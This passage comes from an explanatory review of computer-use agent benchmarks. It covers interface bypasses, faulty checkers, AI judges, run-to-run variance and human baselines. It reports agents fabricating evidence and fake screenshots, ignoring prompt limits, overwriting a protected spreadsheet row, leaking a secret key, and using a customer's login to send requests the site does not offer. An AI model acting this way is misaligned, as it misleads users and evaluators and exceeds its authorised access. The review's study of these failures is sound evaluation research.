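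Commands did so badly here, even though an agent without images could match a screen agent on OSWorld, because Zhou and colleagues didn't allow free use of the shell. They let their command-line agents look at files and call the packaged commands, but instructed them in the prompt not to edit files directly or write their own scripts to do the work. The packaged commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual conditions the scoring programs tested. In a sample of 80 failed runs, 94% failed mainly because a command was missing or didn't work as documented.

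Zhou and colleagues then had Codex read the scoring programs and repair the commands until they covered every condition. With the repaired set, GPT-5.5's score rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. This is an upper bound, as they acknowledge, because people who build commands for real users can't know in advance what those users will need. But it shows that the 48.2% mostly measured the command set, not the model.

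The repairs helped some programs much more than others. In the note-taking program Obsidian and the reference manager Zotero, success rose from 22.4% to 81.6%. In Chrome, GPT-5.5 completed 6 of 17 tasks both before and after the repairs, while GPT-5.4 completed 15 by screen. Overall, the repaired commands took 163 seconds per task, compared with 456 seconds for GPT-5.4 by screen.

Neither interface is better for everything. One task was to draw a four-page diagram with named pages, labeled shapes and connecting lines. The command-line agents created each of these directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps partway through. In another task, every screen agent added four chapter labels to an Audacity recording, and every command-line agent failed.

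When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which menus to open, and in what order, on 176 tasks, it worked about 20% faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. This means a lack of instructions usually wasn't why the screen agents failed. Lists of shortcuts helped the keyboard-only agent in the A11y-CUA study more, which suggests that agents know menus better than key combinations, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

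In an earlier comparison, *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten open-source programs. The model could use the screen, the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard way to offer a program's functions to an AI model), or both. The researchers modified the programs to report internal events, so that they could recognize a finished task whichever route the model took. According to Li and colleagues, the scores were 70.7% by screen, 53.2% through MCP and 75.1% with both. The model is long out of date, but here too the screen gave better results than an incomplete set of functions, and having both added only about four points.

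### Ways to enforce "only"

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to tell it what not to do. Zhou and colleagues relied on this, using prompts that barred the screen agents from running code or shell commands. This method requires no changes to the machine, but it works only if the model complies. In *WeaveBench*, many runs contained fabricated evidence even though every agent had instructions not to fabricate any and could openly skip a part it was unable to do. Prompts can also leave gaps. For example, a ban on opening a terminal doesn't clearly cover typing code into an address bar.

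Designers can instead restrict the harness to certain actions. Shen and colleagues describe an action space for OS-Omni with pointer actions, key combinations, typing, scrolling and touch gestures, but no action for running commands. An agent can still type commands into a terminal window. OS-Omni scores only the final state, so an agent that solves a Linux task from a terminal gets full credit, unless the instructions or the machine's setup rule out using one.

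To remove the shell, test designers need to uninstall the terminal and also block launchers and the terminal inside VS Code. Many programs also have their own scripting console. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent had to use FreeCAD, a program for designing mechanical parts, to rebuild a metal bracket from a drawing. It built the model mainly by writing Python in FreeCAD's console. That console is part of FreeCAD, so removing it would mean testing the agent on a different program. Removing the shell would also make some of OSWorld's terminal tasks impossible, including the one with the frozen LibreOffice.

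The fourth option is to let the agent do what it likes and inspect the run afterwards. Li and colleagues use an AI model as the judge. It reads the record of the run, opens the files and screenshots, and looks for nine kinds of shortcut, such as fake screenshots and made-up measurements. The score for a task is

*s* = 0 if *h* = 1, and otherwise *s* = min(*p*, *d*)

where *h* is 1 if the judge finds strong evidence of a shortcut, *p* is the average of eight ratings of the work and *d* is the correctness of the files the agent delivered. A score of at least 0.8 counts as a pass. Unlike *g*(*s*<sub>T</sub>), this depends on what the agent did along the way.

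GPT-5.5 passed 61 of the 114 tasks when the judge was given only the delivered files, and 38 when the judge was given the whole run. Not all of the 23 lost passes were interface bypasses, since the second judge checks for every kind of shortcut and the ratings in *p* can also bring a run below 0.8. The most common form of cheating in the failed runs was producing an image of a result that didn't exist, which is closer to forgery than to using a different tool.

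Inspection can also fail, because a judge can miss a bypass or penalize honest work. Somebody still has to decide which routes to forbid, and the judge has to understand commands, since an agent like GPT-5.5 may click a button through the shell.

Li and colleagues also tried to make bypassing the interface pointless, by accepting only tasks that need both the screen and the command line. Without one or the other, no model passed more than 3.5% of the tasks, while the best model with both passed 35.1%. This doesn't prove that the tasks require both, because the screen-only agents failed when screenshots filled up the model's memory before the task was over, which is a limit of the model and its harness rather than of working through the screen.

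A keyboard-only test of graphical software needs a combination of these methods. Disabling pointer actions prevents mouse use, removing the terminal and the launcher blocks the easiest ways around the interface, and inspection can catch runs that used a scripting console or the address bar. If the designers only disable pointer actions, an agent could score high without ever learning to move the focus.

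### Competent work or a spoiled measurement

People who build and use agents disagree about whether bypassing the interface is a problem. Epoch AI counts terminal use as part of using a computer and thinks terminal tasks are appropriate in a broad benchmark, as long as readers know they are there. This makes sense from the user's side. Someone who wants 2,000 spreadsheet rows filled in has no reason to prefer 999 mouse drags to one script, and would praise an employee who wrote the script.

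Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that some work can only be done through the interface, that bypasses have side effects because nobody designed the software for them, and that working out a website's internals is harder than the click it replaces. The company is developing agents that work through the interface, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

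The argument about difficulty holds only for some software. GPT-5.5 needed 138 steps to select a hotel room, which takes a person a minute or two. But on OSWorld, where most of the work involves files and settings, the agent without images needed half as many steps as the one with screenshots. Scripts are efficient when a program stores its data in a documented format, but slow when the agent first has to discover how a website works.

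There is good evidence that bypassing the interface can cause side effects. One OSWorld 2.0 task is to add approved purchases to an order form. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the visible program and kept the form intact, though it missed one of the approvals. In another task, GPT-5.5 delivered a slide animation as a series of pictures, which the user couldn't have edited. A program's interface contains checks and defaults that a script has to reproduce, and the agent may not know they exist.

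Steelman Labs also writes that most OSWorld 2.0 tasks were bypassed rather than solved as intended, though the benchmark didn't forbid code. The counts in *OSWORLD 2.0* support this claim for both GPT-5.5 (103 of 108 tasks) and Opus 4.7 (82 of 108) if a bypass is any meaningful use of code or direct file editing. If code has to be the main approach, the counts support the claim only for GPT-5.5.

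Even if the route worked, it may not have been acceptable. The hotel customer would presumably have been content with the checkout page, but the owner of a real website might object to an agent using a customer's login to send requests that the site doesn't offer to the public. XLANG Lab's researchers treat the run as a safety failure and say the agent should have asked for help or stopped.

Most of the disagreement goes away once it's clear what a score is supposed to support.

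| Claim | What a successful bypass says about it |
|---|---|
| The agent can produce the result on an ordinary computer | Supports it, if the result is correct and the user would allow the route |
| The agent can operate programs through windows and menus | Very little |
| The agent can work without a mouse | Supports it for machines with a shell, but not for those without one |
| The agent can react to a moving screen | Nothing, if a script did the reacting |
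| The agent keeps to the limits it has been given | Counts against it, if the instructions ruled the route out |

The second row reads "very little" because an agent that bypasses the interface might still have been able to use it. Sometimes a script is the better choice. But when an agent turns to a script after many failed clicks, as GPT-5.5 did with the pop-up, the run is some evidence that the agent has trouble using the interface, even though it counts as a success.

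Researchers who keep the full record of each run can publish two success rates, one for all correct results and one that leaves out the bypasses, so they don't have to choose between these claims before they run a test. The first rate would matter to an employer choosing an agent for machines with a shell, and the second to someone who needs an agent for a locked-down office computer, where it can't open a terminal or install anything.

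## What counts as completing a task

A success rate depends on how researchers decide that a task is done. OSWorld and Terminal-Bench use final-state checks, which inspect the computer after the agent stops. Other benchmarks split a task into subgoals and count how many the agent reached, or have a second AI model judge the record of the run. Each method misjudges some runs, and the resulting error in the success rate can be larger than the gaps between leading models' scores.

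### Checkers that disagree with the user

In one OSWorld task, the user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big to click and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The sheet opens at 260%, and the checking script tests only whether the zoom level went down. Epoch AI found that an agent could click on the zoom bar, shrink the sheet to an unusable 10%, and still pass.

Checkers can also be too strict. In another task, the user wants to see the rental cars available at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The script requires the times to be noon on both days, which is not in the instruction, so an agent can show the right cars for the right dates and still fail.

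Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, describe four more OSWorld tasks in which the checker rejected a sensible result:

| What the user asked for | What the agent did | What the checker required |
|---|---|---|
| Make Times New Roman the default font | Changed the default for the open document | A new default for all future documents |
| Switch off "Dim screen when inactive" | Switched off dimming | A different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive |
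| Add a note "APP" to a slide | Added a comment | "APP" in the speaker notes |
| List five addresses of self-service machines in a district of Shenzhen | Listed five addresses | Exactly three entries |

The dimming and address tasks have faulty checkers, because an agent that follows the instruction fails. The font and note tasks have unclear instructions. A human assistant would probably ask what the user meant, but an OSWorld agent has to guess.

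To measure how much this matters, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a model rewrite the instructions to state what the checkers test. GPT-5's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 70.2% to 73.1%. Some of this gain came from extra help with the tasks, such as a rewritten instruction that included the web address of a researcher's profile, which the agent would otherwise have had to find. But part of GPT-5's shortfall came from not knowing what the checkers tested, which has little to do with operating a computer.

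OSWorld's reference answers can be wrong too. For one price calculation, the answer file lists 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors.

*ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark of small tasks on individual interface controls, is stricter. It checks the committed state, so an agent that picks the right value but doesn't press a required Apply button fails. Each task also has a list of states that are close to the right one but must not pass. For the zoom task, that list would presumably include 10%.

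### Correct results with unwanted extras

A checker that confirms the requested change usually doesn't check anything else on the machine. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the example of an agent that uploads a project to the code-hosting site GitLab, as asked, but also publishes a secret access key, which creates a security problem for the user.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) calls such results collateral damage, meaning changes the agent makes during ordinary work without the user's authorization. An ordinary benchmark task need only define the desired result, but a test for collateral damage also has to state which objects the agent may edit, which fields it may change and whether it may notify anyone.

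Unrequested changes seem uncommon in simple office tasks. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports an audit of every request that changed data in about 5,800 runs. The checkers for those runs confirmed only that the requested record existed. Agents working from a terminal created duplicate records on 2 of 200 tasks, and agents with ready-made tools created none. Other unrequested changes were also rare. However, each task took place in one session on one platform, so the agents could do less damage than in a job that involves a user's email, files and online accounts.

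A final-state check could compare the whole machine with its starting state and fail any run that changed anything the task didn't require. But a working computer constantly writes logs and temporary files, so the test designers would have to decide in advance which differences are harmless. The comparison would also miss a message the agent had sent to someone else.

### An audit of 150 recorded failures

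*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. It found that 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 runs the checker rejected valid work, and in the other 7 the task was broken.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Failures audited | Valid work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
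| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Copies of websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | Websites, with tasks that depend on images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | ServiceNow, a system for office workflows | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | Questions about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

One OSWorld task is a question about the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. In a WebArena task, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but failed because its answer didn't match the expected text. In the broken AssistantBench tasks, agents ran into obstacles such as dead search engines and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

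Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately reviewed every run using its screenshots and the agent's written reasoning. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed. The reviewers differed on the share of wrong verdicts in those 104 runs, from 7.7% according to Claude to 20.2% according to one of the human groups. The overall share was 15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0% that accounts only for the size of the sample.

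The size of the correction depends on how often an agent fails. If *s* is the reported score and *f* is the share of recorded failures that were valid work, the corrected score is

*s*′ = *s* + *f*(1 − *s*)

An agent that scores 60% is marked as failing the other 40% of tasks. Counting 10.7% of those failures as successes adds 0.107 × 40, or about 4.3 points, for a corrected score of 64.3%. Leaving out the broken tasks as well would raise it to about 65.5%.

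A stronger agent may have a different *f*. If *f* is 14.0%, the OSWorld rate in the audit, the checkers reject valid work on 5.6% of all tasks for an agent that scores 60%. If they rejected valid work on the same tasks for an agent that scored 86%, those tasks would make up 40% of its failures, because it has fewer real failures. Stronger agents might also be better at guessing what the checkers accept, which would reduce that share. Nobody seems to have audited the failures of the current top-scoring agents.

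The correction is also one-sided. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit can't detect runs that passed and shouldn't have, like a zoom level of 10%. If *w* is the share of passes that were wrong, the full correction is

*s*′ = *s*(1 − *w*) + *f*(1 − *s*)

If the score is 60% and *f* is 10.7%, the two kinds of error cancel when *w* is about 7%. If more than that share of the passes were wrong, the true score would be below 60%. The audit shows that checkers reject a fair amount of good work, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores are too low overall.

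Faulty scoring isn't specific to desktop tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an automated search for defects in 34 tasks that a separate project had collected from many agent benchmarks. Reviewers confirmed defects in 12 of the 14 tasks the search flagged, including checkers that rejected their own correct reference solutions. They also found defects the search had missed.

Of the 122 genuine failures in the audit by Dong and colleagues, only 13.9% came mainly from carrying out an action badly, for instance by clicking the wrong control, while 29.5% came from repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. In 2024, Xie and colleagues had found inaccurate clicks in more than three quarters of failed OSWorld runs. The studies classify failures differently, but failing to notice that nothing has happened now seems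 to be a bigger problem than missing the target. An agent that works by keyboard also needs to notice when nothing has happened, since a keystroke sent to the wrong place often has no visible effect.

### Counting subgoals

With a pass-or-fail check, an agent that completes eight of nine stages gets the same zero as one that never starts. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates these cases. Its 305 tasks are divided into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, each of which has to be finished before the next. For example, the subgoals for building a quarterly business review include creating a spreadsheet, adding totals, inserting a chart and reusing that chart in a presentation.

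People labeled each step of recorded runs with the subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 hours. Wang and colleagues used the labels to choose a judging model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which then scored all the agents. Its judgments of whether a subgoal was complete matched the human labels 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second person's.

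That is close to human accuracy for one subgoal, but an agent gets credit for a task only if it completes every subgoal that is possible. If the judge's errors were independent, it would assess all nine subgoals of a typical task correctly only about 58% of the time. The errors probably cluster in a few difficult runs, so the real figure should be higher. Many errors also wouldn't change the result, because one missed subgoal is enough to fail the task.

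Claude Opus 5 fully completed 75.7% of the tasks in OSWorld-Pro, against 83.4% in OSWorld. Most of the difference probably comes from harder tasks rather than stricter scoring. A task in OSWorld-Pro needs 3.45 programs on average, versus 1.34 in OSWorld, and some tasks run on versions of Linux that agents rarely encounter. The table below also shows how often each model's clicks and keyboard steps made progress.

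| Model | Tasks fully completed | Subgoals completed | Clicks that made progress | Keyboard steps that made progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 86.9% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0% | 67.9% | 83.1% | 73.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 58.0% | 41.9% | 54.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 39.0% | 78.2% |

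Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are practically tied on whole tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol is well ahead on subgoals. Which model looks better therefore depends on whether unfinished work is useful to the user, as it may be for a business review but not for a bank transfer.

The models also have different weaknesses. About a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's keyboard steps made no progress, compared with about one in fourteen for Opus 5. MiniMax M3 had trouble with the mouse instead, often missing its target, for example when trying to close a window. A single success rate would not show this difference, even though GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 need different kinds of training.

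An agent may type correctly and still make no progress on a step because it is following a bad plan or pressing a key to check something. The judge was also much less accurate at recognizing progress than completion, so small differences between models mean little. These figures don't predict scores in a keyboard-only condition, because the agents had a mouse and were free to use keys only where they found them convenient. GPT-5.6 Sol's score might drop more than Opus 5's without a mouse, but that would need a separate test.

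Subgoals can also be unfair to an agent that uses an unexpected method. Each one in OSWorld-Pro names a program, so an agent that produced the whole spreadsheet with a script might skip stages the judge checks for. Counting subgoals equally also gives saving a file as much credit as building a chart. According to Epoch AI, OSWorld 2.0 gives its checkpoints different weights, but this addresses the problem only if the weights are sensible.

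### Asking another model

A judging model can accept routes that nobody foresaw and detect side effects, but it can also mistake a failure for a success. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares the verdicts of three judges with those of people on 140 web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark passed 45% of the runs that people considered failures. The paper's own system, the Universal Verifier, passed 1% of them, but it also failed almost a third of the runs that people considered successes.

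The last column below shows how these error rates affect the score of an agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time. It is calculated from the other two columns.

| Judge | Failures it passed | Successes it failed | Score it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 45% | 24% | 63.6% |
| WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 49.0% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 41.2% |

WebVoyager's judge comes closest to the true score because it wrongly passes about as many runs as it wrongly fails. But many of the runs it passes actually failed, whereas nearly every run that the Universal Verifier passes succeeded. To find out whether a judge is reliable, researchers have to compare its verdicts with people's on each run, not just compare the total scores.

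Some runs fail unfairly because the judge invents requirements, which Rosset and colleagues call phantom criteria. A judge that writes its criteria and scores the run in a single step also tends to tailor them to what the agent did, so the Universal Verifier writes them first, from the instruction alone. It then checks separately for unrequested side effects, such as buying a warranty along with a product, because criteria written in advance can't cover every possible mistake.

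Judging a run also requires specifying whether the score measures the agent's process or the outcome for the user. Suppose an agent finds the right product but can't buy it because the shop requires a login that the user never supplied. Rosset and colleagues give such a run full marks for process and a fail for outcome. A benchmark that reports only process scores will make agents look more useful than they are, while outcome scores alone will penalize agents for obstacles outside their control.

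Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. On a second set of 106 runs, the Universal Verifier agreed with human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. After reading the verifier's reasons, the reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. People evidently overlook some failures in a long series of screenshots.

### How much of a score is luck

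Even with perfect scoring, a result on 361 tasks is an estimate of how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. The standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and the 95% margin is about twice that. For a score of 60% on 361 tasks, the margin is about 5 points either way. For Claude Fable 5's 86.0%, it is 3.6 points, which gives a range from about 82% to 90%. Yutori lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for this result, but only because the entry covers a single run, so there was no second score to compare it with.

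When two agents attempt the same tasks, a paired comparison is more precise because it ignores the tasks on which they got the same result. McNemar's test counts the tasks that only the first agent solved, *b*, and those that only the second solved, *c*:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the agents were equally good, χ² would exceed 3.84 by chance less than 5% of the time. Suppose the first agent solves 20 tasks that the second fails, and the second solves 10 that the first fails. The first leads by 2.8 percentage points, but χ² is only 3.3, so the lead could easily be luck.

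The same agent can also pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. If each run of a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then over *k* runs

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

P(success every time) = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

A single average isn't enough, because it would be 60% both for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task and for one that always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and never on the others.

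| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over single runs | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five runs | 99.0% | 60% |
| Success in all five runs | 7.8% | 60% |

Agent A is more useful to someone who can check each result and try again. Agent B is better for unattended work, as long as the user knows which tasks it can do.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task in a harness called Agent S3. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and every time on about 36%. On the roughly 42% of tasks where it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, the result of a single run would have depended partly on luck.

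Researchers don't know *p* and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues estimate the chance of *k* successes in a row as

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. They then average this over all tasks. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, which gives 46.7%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead raises the observed success rate to the power *k*, which would give 51.2% here. That method is simpler but tends to come out too high when there are few runs. It also leaves out runs that failed because of the test machinery, such as a crashed virtual machine, so that the result describes the agent alone.

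Small differences in the environment account for some of the variation. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed only the time zone and cosmetic details, such as the wallpaper, the pointer size and the side of the screen with the program icons, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words made two smaller models more consistent and a third less so.

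### What a step limit cuts off

A step limit can make an agent fail a task that it would have completed with more steps. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out by hand how a person would do each OSWorld task and found that the leading agents of 2025 took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. With a 50-step limit, an agent that takes 2.7 times as many steps as necessary would run out on a task that needs 19, while one that takes 1.4 times as many could finish tasks that need up to 35.

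The median OSWorld task needs six steps, according to Epoch AI, and about 12% of tasks need more than 20. A limit of 50 steps therefore affects a minority of tasks, but the original limit of 15 would stop the least efficient of those agents on any task that needs more than five. This helps explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained much more from raising the limit from 15 to 50 than from 50 to 100.

A run can also pass just within the step limit. One agent that Abhyankar and colleagues timed finished setting up a restricted user account on its 50th step, the last one allowed, so one more wrong click would have made the run a failure. A high limit, by contrast, hides waste. In an OSWorld-Pro run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the task.

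### Which humans?

The students who set OSWorld's human baseline completed 72.36% of the tasks, and Xie and colleagues don't break down why they failed the rest. Epoch AI assumes that some instructions were unclear, some tasks were invalid, and some students weren't motivated enough to finish the harder ones. Of these, only motivation is about the students rather than the tasks, and better pay might have improved it.

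With only a few participants, the choice of people matters a great deal. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports how four people did on their first and second attempts at each web task.

| Person | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 88.6% | 85.7% |
| A2 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| A3 | 74.3% | 80.0% |
| A4 | 60.0% | 74.3% |

An agent that scored 75% would beat two of these four people on their first attempt but only one on their second. The weakest person improved by 14 points with practice, and the strongest didn't improve, though the four didn't necessarily do the same tasks.

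Familiarity also affects how people read instructions. In one OSWorld task, the agent must align text boxes on three slides. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought it was impossible to tell whether to move the boxes or the text inside them, while the other thought the meaning was fairly clear. The reviewers noticed that people who knew the conventions for a kind of document were less likely to find instructions for editing it hopelessly ambiguous. An experienced office worker might therefore score higher than the students partly by guessing better what the checker will accept.

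Time limits matter for the same reason as step limits. A significant number of OSWorld tasks took the students around 15 minutes, and Epoch AI attributes much of that time to learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP. A five-minute cutoff would probably have lowered the baseline, and an hour of practice beforehand would probably have raised it.

For a keyboard-only test, the human baseline also depends on which input devices the participants could use. In the A11y-CUA study, the keyboard-only agent trailed the sighted participants, who had a mouse, by 57 points. It trailed the blind participants by 43 points, which is a fairer comparison because they, like the agent, had no mouse.

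## From keyboard tests to general agency

The choice of human baseline matters because people use it to support a much larger claim, that a model which keeps up with people at a screen and keyboard could do most of what people do there. Such a model would have general agency over digital work. General agency is the ability to pursue goals successfully across many kinds of task and environment, including unfamiliar ones. There are several versions of the argument, and most of them rely on four premises:

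1. People do much of their important work through a computer.
2. A keyboard and screen aren't tailored to any particular task, so when a model succeeds with them, the success belongs to the model.
3. The tasks in the tests represent the range of things people do on computers.
4. A model that matches people who use the same interface has comparable ability.

The conclusion needs all four, so a gap in any one of them weakens it.

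### Teleprinters, video games and remote workers

Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed testing a machine through typed conversation. An interrogator questions two players in another room and has to work out which one is the machine. Turing wanted a teleprinter, a typewriter that sends its text down a wire, to connect the rooms so that looks and voices wouldn't count. This had the advantage of "drawing a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. Typed questions could also cover almost any of the "fields of human endeavour". But Turing was asking whether machines can think, and the machine in his game only has to answer questions, without getting anything done outside the conversation.

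OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) applied the idea to software. It was a platform for measuring an AI's "general intelligence" on a thousand games and browser tasks. Agents saw the pixels on the screen and sent keyboard and mouse input, which would let researchers train a single agent on "any task a human can complete with a computer". OpenAI chose this interface because it works with any existing program without access to its code, and because people already know how to use it, so human scores make a "meaningful baseline".

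Eight years later, OpenAI described the model behind Operator as having "a universal interface for AI to interact with the digital world", with which an agent could navigate "any software tool designed for humans". In trials listed in the same announcement, the model created a shopping list in a to-do app in 10 out of 10 attempts, but formatted text correctly in an online HTML editor in only 4 out of 10. OpenAI explained that the model had trouble with interfaces it had rarely encountered in training.

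The most ambitious version comes from *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay series by a former OpenAI researcher. He expected models to "use a computer like a human would" and to become a "drop-in remote worker" that would join video calls, message colleagues and use the company's software. Such a worker could automate "all the jobs that could be done remotely". But computer use was only one of three abilities he thought models still lacked, and probably the easiest to add. They would also have to get to know a company as a new employee does, and to work on one problem for weeks.

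In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposed a test based on remote work. Ng defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In the Turing-AGI Test, a judge designs several days of work for a machine or a skilled professional to do on a computer with internet access and programs such as Zoom. The work might be to train as a call center operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it can "carry out the work task as well as a skilled human".

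### How much work a screen can reach

In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) classified every occupation and estimated that 37% of jobs in the United States can be done entirely from home. These jobs account for 46% of wages, so they pay on average about 45% more than the rest. Dingel and Neiman also applied the classification to 85 other countries and found that poorer ones had a smaller share of such jobs. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, they regard 37% as an upper bound, and just over 5% of Americans worked from home before the pandemic.

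These figures measure where people can work, so the share of work that goes through a keyboard and screen could be higher or lower than 37%. A therapist who sees patients by video may work from home and hardly type. A hospital nurse can't work from home but may spend hours of each shift entering records. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* gives a similar figure, 42%, for the share of jobs in which generative AI could automate at least half of the activities. Because the two estimates measure different things, their similarity doesn't confirm either one.

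A more serious objection is that remote work depends on other work. Dingel and Neiman themselves warn in CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?* that jobs people can do at home and jobs they can't probably complement each other. An architect's drawings, for example, are worth little if nobody can put up the building. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* still finds that automating all remote work would double the economy in the most conservative scenario, and grow it more than tenfold in the one its author considers more likely.

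A standard formula from economics shows why such estimates vary so much. Suppose AI makes remote work practically unlimited while the amount of other work stays the same. The economy then grows by a factor of at most

(1 − *a*)<sup>σ/(σ − 1)</sup>

where *a* is remote work's original share of income and σ, which has to be below 1 for there to be a limit at all, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If *a* is 0.46, the share of wages above, the limit is about 1.9 times the original economy when σ is 0.5 and about 11.8 times when σ is 0.8. These values of σ are only illustrations, but a modest disagreement about σ is enough to separate a doubling from a tenfold increase.

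The premise still holds, because even the low estimates amount to a lot of well-paid work, and a model that could do it would be very important even if it could do nothing else. But much of remote work is talking to people, which a test with only a keyboard and screen leaves out. Ng's test includes it, since the call center operator has to take calls.

### Who gets the credit

The claim that a model's success with a keyboard is its own is partly right, because a keyboard does none of the planning. A model that books a trip by typing into airline websites has to choose the flights itself, whereas a special command for booking trips might choose them for it.

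But the model doesn't use the keyboard alone. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, attribute results to a configured system:

*S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*)

*M* is the model, *H* the harness, *E* the environment and *U* the person or institution that delegates the task. Changing any of them can change the score. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, for example, GPT-6 Astra did far better with the same controls in a harness that preserved more of its memory.

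The harness may also have affected the results on OS-Omni, the benchmark that spans desktops, phones and the web. Shen and colleagues gave the agents only the current screenshot and their three most recent steps, although people needed an average of 67.5 steps per task. In one run, an agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. In another, it made five travel bookings, including one duplicate, and left out one that the user wanted. The first transfer may have already dropped out of the agent's view by the time it sent the second, so the harness may have contributed to errors that look like failures to keep track of a plan.

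An agent's success rate also depends on the software it operates. *A Decade in a Day* reports an experiment on 255 tasks in six desktop programs, in which the researchers varied the version of the program while keeping the agent, task and checker fixed. They used two fairly small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts passed. Each model did better with the newest version of every program than with the oldest. The largest change was in QGIS, a program for making maps, where Haiku's success rate rose from 33% to 65%.

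One QGIS task was to color a world map by GDP, in bands of equal width. In the old version, the agent had to define eleven bands itself with poorly documented functions, and it failed after 33 turns. The new version has a single operation that creates all the bands from one number. QGIS's developers had thus done part of the planning, and the agent finished in 11 turns without being any better at planning itself.

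Those agents wrote code instead of using a screen, but the same thing happens in graphical programs. A booking form that rejects a return date earlier than the departure date catches a planning error for any user. Menus group related commands, and a grayed-out button shows that a step is missing. This help applies to every task the program supports, so even a general interface can account for part of an agent's success.

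Graphical interfaces are designed for human eyes and hands, so a model that uses them has to overcome obstacles that a more suitable interface would remove. This makes its success more impressive, though the obstacles may be fairly small. *A Decade in a Day* reports that DeepSeek's success rate was only six points higher with commands built specially for agents than with the programs' own functions (74.5% versus 68.5%). Models can also sometimes avoid the obstacles altogether. Li and colleagues found that an agent without images matched a screen agent on OSWorld.

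Zhu and Cai distinguish three kinds of improvement that people tend to conflate when they call a system more autonomous. A model can choose better actions (policy competence), its harness can give it access to more software (action coverage), or its developers can get better at checking and containing what it does (assurance). A "universal interface" greatly increases coverage as soon as a developer connects it, but it doesn't make the model more competent.

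### Ahead on Linux, behind on the iPhone

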